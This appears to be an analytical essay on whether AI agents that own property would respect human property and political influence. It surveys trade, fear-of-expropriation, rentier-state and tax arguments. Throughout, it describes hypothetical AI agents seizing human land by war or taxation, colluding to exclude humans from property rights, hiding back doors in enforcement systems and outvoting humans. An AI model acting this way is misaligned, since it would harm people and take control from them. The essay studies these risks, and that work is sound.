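Salib and Goldstein cite several studies of trade between people. In *Globalization and Peace* (1999), Barbieri and Schneider counted about twice as many studies that linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. These are correlations, and peace may encourage trade as much as the reverse.

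*Valuing Peace* (2019) avoids that problem with an experiment. Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and they were more likely to vote for peace. But a vote isn't the same as a decision to fight, and a two-to-one balance of studies leaves many on the other side. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein themselves list the First World War among the wars that fear of a rising power may have caused.

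In all these cases, both sides were human and each had something the other wanted. The evidence gives some support to the idea that trade would discourage conflict while people still have useful work to offer AI agents, but we can't infer from it what would happen once they no longer do.

### Why landlords are less safe than workers

Salib and Goldstein concede that their result fails once people have nothing to offer. People could sell land and other resources, but only until they had sold them all. In the long run, Salib and Goldstein say, human work has to stay valuable to AI systems. To argue that it will, they rely mainly on comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee a living wage.

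People who live on rental income would be at risk sooner than people who work for AI agents. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the rule that those with the power to take human property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, was more than the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Under this rule, only the cost of stealing protects a landlord who produces nothing. An agent that attacks a woman it hired to repair its servers loses the repairs, but an agent that takes a field it rents from her for $2,000 a year still has the field and no longer pays the rent.

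Keeping the peace could require people to give up much of their property. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the agents were instead 95% sure to win, they could expect 76% from a war, and people could hold at most 24% before the agents would do better by fighting. People who started with 90% could expect to lose most of it, either in a war or in a settlement to avoid one.

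Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could deter AI systems from war by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems far more than people. But this wouldn't deter an AI system that could win instantly and without damage.

### Would each agent fear being next?

Guive argues that AI agents that held property would have reason to leave people's property alone, even if people did no work. Property in Alaska, apart from what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and they would win the war if Alaska resisted. He thinks they hold back mainly because owners everywhere else would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. AI agents would run the same risk if they took people's property.

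Assadi's main evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to abolish private trade and take over industry. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the loss of property rights did not cause all of this decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone, whereas the worry here is that AI agents would take it only from humans.

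Filan objects that agents could distinguish between those who do something useful and those who don't, so an agent that still worked would have nothing to fear. Guive answers that any AI system may become obsolete. When newer systems overtake it, it will have to live on its savings, as people do, so it won't want a rule that lets others take property from those who are no longer useful. This answer assumes that AI will keep improving and that old systems won't be able to keep up. Filan thinks AI systems may be much easier to upgrade than people, since engineers can inspect and change them directly. If so, an agent might never expect to become obsolete. Guive asks why people couldn't be upgraded too.

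This fear would protect people better if they owned a smaller share of all wealth. Suppose they own a fifth, and the agents seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every agent becomes 25% richer. But if the seizure also creates a chance of more than 20% that an agent will later lose everything, that agent is worse off on average. More generally, if the seizure costs nothing to carry out, the risk at which an agent breaks even equals people's share of wealth. If people own half of all wealth, they are safe only if the agents see a risk above 50%, whereas if they own 1%, a risk slightly above 1% is enough.

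Insecurity has sometimes spread in the way Guive describes. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of its victims, many of them rich merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. The Inquisition carried on anyway, because it kept the assets while the rest of the country bore the cost.

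The Cherokees are a harder case for Guive. By his account, they had treaties with the American government and had succeeded at modern farming, which President Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Guive blames racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers out, and he thinks the removal was a mistake even for the government, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers. He may be right, but white landowners had little reason to think they would be next, and their property remained secure.

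Guive also mentions Indian royal houses that kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948. This is an encouraging example of weak owners keeping their property under a much stronger power, though Britain governed partly through such rulers and so found them useful.

The Cherokee removal suggests a reply to Guive, that AI agents could agree to exclude only humans from property protections. An agent might not fear being excluded next, because even if it became obsolete it wouldn't become human. In the American South, courts protected white people's property for generations while the law treated Black people as property. The line between the two groups was clear enough that white people didn't come to fear the same treatment.

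Guive thinks AI agents would struggle to reach such an agreement. They would have reasons to hide their strengths from each other, and they couldn't easily prove that they would keep a promise, because neural networks are hard to inspect. They might jointly build another AI system to enforce the deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He also points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, even though Amazon is vastly better organised. But a state much stronger than Amazon protects them both, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

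He has a better point about who would side with whom. Most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to a war, and alliances that mix people and AI systems might be more natural than an alliance of all AI systems against all people. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would make them more likely to unite against people, just as being denied rights made slaves more likely to unite in revolt.

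Whether AI agents would go on respecting human property depends largely on how AI develops. If many kinds of agent join the economy gradually and work alongside people, they would have contracts and investments that a mass seizure would put at risk. A single system that outgrew all the others would have no rival strong enough to stop it. Guive puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%, but calls the evidence behind such estimates extremely noisy. Trade could in principle restrain even a single powerful system if it still needed something from people.

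### Taking property by law

AI agents could also take the value of people's land without breaking any law, if they had enough influence over legislation to raise the taxes on it. Suppose an agent would pay $3,000 a year to rent the field from the earlier example, which earns its owner $1,000 a year when she farms it. A tax of $2,000 a year would make farming the field a loss, but she could lease it to the agent and keep $1,000. A tax of $3,000 would take all the rent, so she would still own the field but earn nothing from it, and it would have no value to a buyer. If the government spent the revenue on power stations for AI agents instead of on pensions, the agents would gain as much from the field as if they had seized it.

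Fear that their own property would be taken next would restrain agents less here, because the tax applies to all landowners and each agent can work out in advance what it would pay. Agents that worked for a living and owned little land would gain if the revenue went to things they needed. Agents that had bought land to support themselves once they became obsolete would lose, and would have the same reason as human landlords to oppose the tax.

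Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger, that human governments might tax AI systems until their property rights meant nothing. They point out that few governments do this to foreign companies or immigrants, even though neither can usually vote, because extortionate taxes would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. The owner of a chip factory has some of the same protection, since she can refuse to build another one, but someone who rents out a field doesn't, because the field will still be there whatever she does.

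## How people could lose influence over government

Someone who lives on rent or savings needs a government that protects her property, and so needs some influence over it. People could lose this influence even while getting richer. Governments might stop needing their citizens' work, taxes and military service. AI agents might also take part in politics, by spending money, lobbying, persuading voters or even voting.

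### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people fairly well partly because of elections and partly because they can't function without people's help. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for help may matter more than elections, but is easy to overlook because every government has had it. States that wanted taxes, soldiers and skilled workers had to educate their people and often gave them political rights too. Kulveit and colleagues think that such investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies.

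Taxes are the simplest case. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's pay and spending, a general strike that halves both takes away 40% of its revenue. If AI labour produces nearly everything and people pay only 5% of the taxes, the government loses only 2.5% in the same strike. The strike also no longer stops the trains or closes the power stations, because AI agents run them.

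Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who have friends and relatives among the population. A government that treats the population badly enough risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders, as members of an elite unit did during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, when they were told to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days. Drones would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

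Officials and judges restrain governments by deciding how to apply the law, and citizens can question them about those decisions. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, politicians might still formally make every decision but rely on advice that neither they nor voters could check.

Governments would have good reasons to do all this anyway. AI systems could work faster and more cheaply than officials, wouldn't take bribes, and would help a country keep up with its rivals. Citizens might get less crime and better public services, so they might welcome many of the steps that made them less important.

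The influence of pensioners suggests that governments don't listen only to people they need. Most pensioners don't work, so they can't strike, and no army would recruit them. Yet democratic governments find it very hard to cut their pensions, both because pensioners vote and because they have allies who do work, since most workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners would no longer have allies whose work gave them influence. Votes would still count, but only as long as those who controlled the police and the army accepted election results.

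### What oil did to democracy

Some governments already get most of their money from rent, usually on oil, rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an existing example of what AI might do. A government that doesn't need to tax people can ignore them more easily, and it can use its oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

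The evidence that oil harms democracy is substantial but disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. His results gave some support to the ideas that low taxes and generous public spending reduce demand for democracy, and that oil money pays for stronger security forces.

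Comparing countries can mislead, though, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to build other industries. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore follows each country over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. Countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

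Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only from the 1970s onwards. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. If this explanation is right, whether a government can live on oil money matters more than whether its country has oil.

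*More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui, 2011) looks at oil discoveries instead of exports because finding oil depends partly on geological luck. It estimates that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades. Together, these studies suggest that oil money helps dictatorships survive, but they don't show that it usually destroys democracies.

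Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. It puts much of the revenue into a public fund and continues to tax its citizens heavily. Venezuela was also a democracy that depended on oil, and it later became a dictatorship, so starting as a democracy doesn't guarantee remaining one. Still, the rich democracies would face AI much as Norway faced oil, with elections, courts and a free press already in place.

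But Norway's government still depends on its people, who do most of the country's work, pay much of its tax and serve in its army. Even the most authoritarian oil state needs human police officers, and its rulers have to worry about a revolt. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of new spending on areas such as housing and jobs. Saudi citizens had little say in government, but their rulers still had reason to keep them content. If AI could do the policing, rulers would have less reason to spend the money. The danger from AI may therefore be greater than the experience of oil states suggests.

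### When AI companies pay the taxes

Oil usually belongs to the state, but the income from AI would go first to companies, or to the agents themselves if no one owned them. A government that depended on this income would need to satisfy whoever earned it.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI companies might use this dependence in a worst case, which Carvalho calls a tail risk. In this scenario, as people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more of them need welfare payments. The government has to raise more from companies and capital and negotiate this with the AI industry, which gains a say in how the government spends money.

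AI companies could also withhold their services. If a country's hospitals, banks and factories all ran on AI labour from two or three suppliers, those suppliers could halt the economy, as workers can today through a general strike. Workers replaced by AI would no longer have that power. A supplier could also punish a single firm by giving it slightly worse AI agents, and the firm might never be able to prove it.

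Countries without large AI companies of their own would be in a weaker position. Carvalho gives the example of an AI company that keeps its intellectual property in a tax haven and charges its own foreign branches for using it. If a branch in France earns $100 million and pays $95 million of it in these charges, France can tax only the remaining $5 million.

This kind of power depends on how hard it is to compete with the leading AI companies. Carvalho accepts that it would shrink if anyone could run an excellent AI system cheaply, and he thinks the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made that more likely. A supplier can't force its terms on a government that can switch to another supplier, although a few companies might still dominate the services built on cheap AI.

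Cheap AI would not make workers necessary again, however. Carvalho draws on the theory that European elites accepted democracy in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed people to grow his food, keep his accounts and shoe his horses. If machines can do this work, the rich lose much of their selfish reason to pay for public schools or a basic income.

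He imagines a family that owns a factory and sells the cars it makes. The government taxes the profits, the workers' wages and whatever the family buys. If the family switches the factory to making robots that grow its food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages to tax. A complete withdrawal from the economy seems far-fetched, because few families could make their own computer chips or medicines, but the government would lose revenue even from a partial one.

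Carvalho's most direct evidence concerns repression and comes from research by Beraja and colleagues. They found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. AI made people easier to ignore in this case even though they were still doing nearly all the work.

People could lose influence over government even if every AI agent has an owner. An army can replace soldiers with drones it owns, and a government can live on taxes from companies that own every agent they use. Whether the agents have owners determines whom the government comes to depend on instead of its citizens.

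### How one loss could lead to another

People who lose their wages might vote for a share of what AI produces, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on this share could make their position more fragile. Suppose a government pays each citizen $100 a day from taxes on AI companies. A citizen would then depend on the government for her income, and an official who dislikes her politics could threaten to stop the payments. The payments make up for her lost wages only if the political system keeps working, and she has less power to keep it working because the government no longer needs her taxes.

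Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which for decades spent money to influence governments and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can lobby for laws that make replacement easier and pay for advertising that makes it seem normal. If this works, the company earns more and can spend more on both.

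Culture, which here includes people's beliefs and values as well as their books and films, does not necessarily follow economic power. So far, a harmful ideology has needed living people to believe in it and spread it, which limits the damage it can do before it runs out of followers. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even as it ruined the people who held it. If the ideology taught that people should hand decisions over to AI, it would also weaken their resistance to losing their jobs and their influence over government.

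In this account, people could lose influence over government without anyone planning it. A manager automates an office to cut costs, a minister buys AI weapons because a rival country has them, and a voter supports both because they seem to work. Kulveit and colleagues think the combined result could be permanent, and that people might eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

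The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but disputes that everyone would. Power would instead be held by a small number of owners, executives and officials. If people own the AI agents, they receive the agents' income, and those with capital can have AI systems invest it well. Even if agents earned their own wages, a government could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. The critique guesses that a future in which AI systems do what people intend but all people still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

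For most citizens, it may not matter much whether a few billionaires control the government or nobody does, since they can't influence it either way. The difference matters more for what happens afterwards, because a small human elite might still care about other people, or at least about keeping the planet habitable for itself.

The dispute is mostly about whether those at the top would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost it. It argues that they would be few enough to reach an agreement, and that honest AI advisers could warn them where events were heading. It also argues that because the process is gradual, people would have time to study it and respond.

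A reply published with the essay questions whether the people formally in charge of large institutions really control them. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had considerable control over it and now has almost none. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister, who would sign whatever they gave her. If they instead served one leader personally, the country would have moved far from democracy towards dictatorship.

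Another commenter objects that English kings did not give up their power peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later monarchs gave up more power knowing what had happened to earlier ones. The monarchy does show that a title can survive long after the power that went with it, but on this reading its history fits a violent takeover by AI better than a gradual one.

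The proposed solutions also rely on the government. Property and tax-funded payments depend on the state today too, but people who can work have wages to fall back on. If the government seizes a nurse's savings, she can live on next month's pay, but someone whose work nobody wants may have nothing left.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the view it criticises. It describes a scenario with around twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of people whose agreement would be needed. Each side wants proof that the other's AI systems will keep a promise, but neither will let the other inspect its systems because that could give away secrets. Meanwhile, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing and buy AI systems that don't contradict them. The essay finds this case more convincing than expected, but less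 worrying than a deliberate seizure of power by people or AI systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that accounts of gradual disempowerment include many processes that make matters worse and almost none that counteract them. People react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has already done to them. Bank customers, for example, can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money because they expect it to fail. He therefore thinks major social conflict could begin well before AI can replace everyone.

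History gives Jedlička's objection some support. Carvalho himself says that the threat of socialist revolution during industrialisation led governments to build welfare states. But those workers could stop the factories, and they outnumbered the police. People who mobilise against AI while employers and armies still need them would have the same advantages. A movement that starts twenty years later may have only its votes, so the objection is most reassuring if people react early.

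### Votes for minds that can be copied

Unowned agents would have their own political interests, such as cheap electricity, low taxes on computing and laws against switching them off. Voting would be the most direct way to pursue these, but no country allows AI agents to vote.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) considers how people might live alongside AI systems whose welfare matters morally. One difficulty it raises is that such minds could reproduce much faster than people, which makes it hard to give each of them the same rights as a person. If a town with 10,000 human voters gave a vote to one AI agent and to each of its copies, and their number doubled every week, they would outnumber the human voters after 14 weeks.

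Someone could also run copies of an agent just for polling day. If an agent costs $1 an hour to run, they could run 10,001 copies for 24 hours for about $240,000 and outvote the whole town. The copies would probably all agree, so one opinion would get 10,001 votes. Making all copies share a single vote would prevent this, but, as with redistribution, someone would have to decide which agents count as copies.

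Companies already present a small version of the problem, because anyone can set up another one for a modest fee. Companies generally can't vote, but some Delaware towns have let them vote in local elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, one property manager legally voted 31 times through the companies he controlled, and the city later changed its rules. The City of London, London's financial district, still lets businesses appoint voters, but the number depends on how many people work for them. That makes it harder to gain votes by registering more companies, as long as AI agents don't count as workers.

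*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which robots gain the right to vote and people eventually starve because solar panels replace farmland. AI systems first advise politicians, who more or less promise voters that they will follow the AI's recommendations. This works well, and the economy improves. Many people also come to see robots as friends, and campaigners argue that owning them is slavery. Some countries let AI systems run for office, and some ban the ownership of intelligent robots. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons, and humans become a minority of the electorate. When farmland starts to disappear, people can still protest, but they no longer have enough votes to win an election.

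The story moves implausibly fast, with robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Its least convincing step is that human voters agree to become a minority. Democracies have extended the vote to people they used to exclude, but none of those groups could double in size in a week. The early part, in which politicians follow AI advisers, is easier to believe because it requires no change in the law. AI systems could have a great deal of influence over government long before anyone proposed letting them vote.

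Giving political weight to owned agents would mostly help their owners. Before the American Civil War, the Constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population when dividing House seats among the states. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so the extra seats increased the power of white voters in the slave states. A rule that gave a district more seats because it had more AI agents could similarly benefit whoever controlled the agents' votes, or voters who lived near data centres.

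### Money and lobbying

AI agents could influence elections without being able to vote. Kulveit and colleagues point out that American companies have the right to political speech and to fund political activity, although they have no conscience and can't go to prison. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, they have been able to spend unlimited amounts supporting or opposing candidates, as long as they act independently of the campaigns. They still can't donate directly to candidates for federal office. As LoPucki warned, a software-controlled company would have the same rights.

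Suppose that in the village of ten people, where unowned agents keep $18,000 of the daily income and people receive $2,000, both agents and people spend 1% of their income on politics. The agents spend $180 a day and the people $20. If two villagers own all the agents, those two control the $180, and the other eight are still heavily outspent. But the money may support very different policies in the two cases. The two owners might want lower taxes on wealth, while unowned agents might want farmland for power stations.

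A candidate who outspends an opponent nine to one won't necessarily get nine times as many votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning, such as home visits and advertising. The best estimate of their effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Money probably has more effect where voters know little about the candidates, as in many primaries and local elections.

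Lobbying may be a better investment, because lobbyists need to convince only a few officials, often on matters the public doesn't follow. A human lobbyist can read a limited number of bills, but an AI agent could run enough copies of itself to read every bill in every state legislature, draft amendments to each one and answer officials' questions at any hour. Companies could buy this service from owned agents, and unowned agents could lobby for themselves.

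Even crude automation can overwhelm a public consultation. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student had submitted with automated software. Officials can ignore identical comments fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to ignore millions that made different points in different styles, unless they stopped reading public comments altogether.

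Kulveit and colleagues note that politicians also look after important businesses without being asked, because their voters' prosperity depends on those businesses. If unowned agents paid most of a region's taxes, its representative would have a reason to protect them even if they never contacted her. The agents could also threaten to move to another country, which they could do in minutes, whereas moving a factory takes years.

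*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* briefly considers companies run entirely by AI, which could own property, make profits and lobby governments. Its author thinks training AI systems to make money this way would create a bad incentive, and would want a human to ultimately own any such company unless there were strong evidence that the systems shared human goals. A human owner wouldn't stop the company from lobbying, but voters could blame the owner and courts could punish them.

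### Persuading voters

AI agents might not need to outspend anyone if they were better at changing people's minds. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. They also raised nearly three times as much real money in donations as equally placed professional canvassers.

The donations are stronger evidence than the survey answers, because people can agree with an argument in a survey without giving anything up. But a donation to a cause doesn't show that the donor would change their vote. Nor does an experiment show how many people would listen to an AI system during an election, when they could ignore it and many others would be competing for their attention.

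In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The successful methods worked largely by getting the model to present a lot of information, and when they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

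Persuasive AI is bad for voters but not necessarily for political competition. A system's persuasiveness depends more on its training and instructions than on its size, so a small party might be able to afford a persuasive one too. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about culture. It argues that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who criticized its privileges, because nobody on its own side was as witty. If AI can produce witty writing cheaply, people who want to defend human interests may need only 1% of their opponents' budget to produce equally engaging material.

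That works if people choose what they read and both sides can reach them. It fails if one company runs the assistant that most voters ask about politics, since that assistant may be the only adviser they consult. Another comment makes the opposite point about money: people in India and Pakistan, often with very little of it, already influence right-wing political debate in the United States through anonymous accounts. An unowned agent could do the same long before it was rich, and its readers might not know that it wasn't human.

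Owned agents can argue for whatever their owners want, so companies, parties and governments that can direct many agents gain persuasive power first. Unowned agents can argue for their own goals. People have reason to worry about both, but even a very selfish owner needs food, clean air and a habitable climate, and so shares some political interests with everyone else, while an agent that runs on solar power may share none of them.

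## Rules that could protect people

Governments still depend on their citizens, so voters can insist on rules about who gets the income from AI labour and what AI agents may own. Some of these rules would help people whether or not the agents have owners, but others deal only with unowned agents and would not help a translator who loses her job to a company's agent.

### Taxing what agents earn

Suppose the village of ten people has a daily income of $20,000. Unowned agents earn 80% of it, or $16,000, and the villagers earn the other $4,000. A 25% tax on the agents' income raises $4,000 a day, or 20% of output. If the government gives it all to the villagers, their income doubles.

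The tax also puts a floor under people's share. If a is the agents' share of output before tax and t is the tax rate, people end up with

(1 − a) + t × a

With a 25% tax, people have 40% of output when agents earn 80%, and about 26% when agents earn 99%. Their share can't fall below 25%, however much agents earn.

This works only for income the tax office can find. If the agents hide half of what they earn, the tax raises $2,000 and the floor drops to 12.5%.

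Relocation does more damage, because agents that leave also stop buying from the villagers. Say $3,000 of the villagers' $4,000 comes from renting land and selling electricity to the agents, and nobody else wants either. If half the agents move abroad to avoid the tax, the villagers lose $1,500 of that income and collect $2,000 in tax. They end up with $4,500, only $500 more than with no tax. If four fifths of the agents leave, the villagers have only $2,400. In this example, the tax makes them poorer once more than about 57% of the agents leave.

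The agents may also make much less taxable profit than their sales would lead one to expect. Once copying has driven the price of an hour of AI work down to its running cost of $1, a tax on profit raises nothing. A 25% tax on sales would raise money, but the agents would have to charge about $1.33 an hour to stay in business. That would raise the ceiling on human wages by a third, and everyone who buys AI labour would pay the higher price.

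### Taxing what can't move

When agents earn only enough to cover their running costs, much of the gain from their work goes to the owners of things agents can't make more of, such as land. Land is practical to tax because it can't be moved abroad or hidden, and its owners can't pass the tax on by charging agents more rent.

If investors need an 8% return to build a chip factory and a tax leaves them with 4%, they won't build it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, therefore separate the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from anything above it. They call the excess "rent", whether it comes from land, radio frequencies or a dataset nobody else has, and they would tax it heavily.

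It's often hard to tell excess profit from a normal return on a risky investment. Suppose ten companies each invest $100 million in AI, nine of them fail, and the tenth makes $1 billion. The winner seems to have made a huge excess profit, but the ten together have only got their money back. If the government taxes the winner heavily and gives the losers nothing, fewer companies will take the risk next time. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax designed to avoid this problem is difficult to run, and that taxes on fixed resources raise only limited revenue today. They expect these taxes to matter more as income shifts away from work.

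A land tax protects people who own no land if they receive the revenue. It works equally well whether the tenant is an unowned agent or a technology company. But it takes income from people who planned to live on rent, so a pensioner with one field could lose more than she gets back.

### When wages and shopping no longer bring in enough

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of national income. If w is the labour share, the formula amounts to

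maximum revenue = w / (1 + ε × w)

where ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, a government can raise at most 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when it is 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing what people buy. People who live on their wealth would also pay this tax, and keeping its rate constant would avoid discouraging saving. With a 25% tax, a woman with $125 can buy $100 worth of goods today. If she invests the money at 4% for a year, she has $130 and can buy $104 worth. Her 4% gain is the same as it would be without the tax.

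Taxing consumption stops working when people are no longer the main consumers. An unowned agent that spends its income on chips and electricity looks to the tax office like a business buying supplies, and value-added taxes generally refund the tax on those. Such an agent could take over a growing share of the economy while paying almost no tax.

For that situation, Korinek and Lockwood propose an annual tax on the capital of autonomous AI systems. They treat setting the tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake, because the capital people leave behind keeps growing. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year.

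Suppose AI systems have $10 trillion of capital that grows by 10% a year before tax. A 4% annual tax on that capital gives people $400 billion in the first year, and the capital keeps growing by 6% a year. An 8% tax gives them $800 billion in the first year, but growth slows to 2%. After about 18 years, the lower tax brings in as much each year as the higher one, and after 50 years it brings in $7.4 trillion a year, compared with $2.2 trillion.

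This is a theoretical result, and the 4% is much less certain than the general point that taking more now leaves less to take later. The result also assumes that the government can value the systems' capital and make the systems pay. Korinek disclosed that he has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

### A tax on tokens

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A token tax would add a percentage to that charge. If a customer's bill is $100 and the tax is 10%, the AI company owes the government $10.

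The tax is due where the customer is, so a company that serves Greek users from a data centre in a tax haven would still owe it in Greece. Countries without AI companies of their own would therefore get some revenue, which Irwin and colleagues count as one of the tax's two main advantages. The other is that governments could check how much a company owes, because most AI companies run their models on rented computers. Under the proposal, the firms that rent out the computers would compare a company's reported token count with their own records. If the count is unreliable, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings.

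Irwin and colleagues admit that only this last resort would work today. An AI company can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, pass off one model as another, or generate hidden text that no auditor sees. A business can also avoid buying tokens by running a free model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such businesses.

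They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because the computation tax on the same work would halve if a model became twice as efficient. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if competition halved the price of those tokens.

A token tax would also exempt business customers to avoid discouraging investment, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend for as long as people are the main consumers. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI agents would then pay no token tax, so the tax would give up one of the usual aims of taxing automation, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. Most of what unowned agents do would also go untaxed, because they would buy computing power to run their businesses or run their own models. A token tax is therefore mainly a way to raise money from owned AI that sells directly to the public.

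Small countries might not be free to introduce an AI tax. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition such as the European Union could resist this pressure. They would delay the tax until AI profits pass some threshold, so that it doesn't drive young companies away.

### Public funds and capital grants

A government can also give people a share of the income by owning part of the economy on their behalf. Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting now, with sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) or "Universal Basic Capital", which would spread ownership of AI companies widely. They see both as insurance, because the holdings become valuable exactly when people would need them. A fund that buys shares like any other investor doesn't discourage companies from building factories.

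In the earlier example where all income comes from shares and the average is $1,000 a day, someone in the poorest half of Americans gets $20. If a public fund held 30% of all shares and paid everyone equally, and all private holdings were 30% smaller, that person would get $314 a day.

How well the fund protects people depends heavily on what it owns. Shares in AI companies pay well if those companies own the agents, but could lose much of their value if the agents become unowned and keep their earnings. Land, power stations and chip factories are safer, since unowned agents would still have to rent land and buy power and chips. A fund with both kinds of asset would protect people in either case.

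Giving the capital to individuals has a different weakness, which is that they can sell it. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and ownership of the country's industry soon became very concentrated. A public fund avoids this problem, but its payments depend on the government. Korinek and Lockwood also mention windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits. These are voluntary, so they protect people only as long as the companies honour them or a court enforces them.

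### Refusing agents legal personhood

Another approach is to stop agents from legally owning anything. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that rules out legal personhood for AI, and Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. In 2025, Ohio Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill that went further. It proposed to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and to make people responsible for the harm their systems cause.

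A ban on legal personhood for AI agents keeps an agent's legal earnings with its owner, who pays tax and lives in a community. It doesn't protect wages or stop a program from holding cryptocurrency. It may not stop the technique that Bayern describes either, because there the legal person is a company and the software only makes its decisions. To prevent that, every state would have to require companies to have a human who is really in charge, because the company could be formed in any state without that rule.

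*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, defends keeping even conscious AI systems as property for a transitional period. It sorts systems into five tiers by their consciousness, self-awareness and ability to act, and a system's lowest score determines its tier. Systems in the middle tiers would get protections like those in animal welfare law. Systems at the top would get limited civil rights, but not the right to vote or reproduce.

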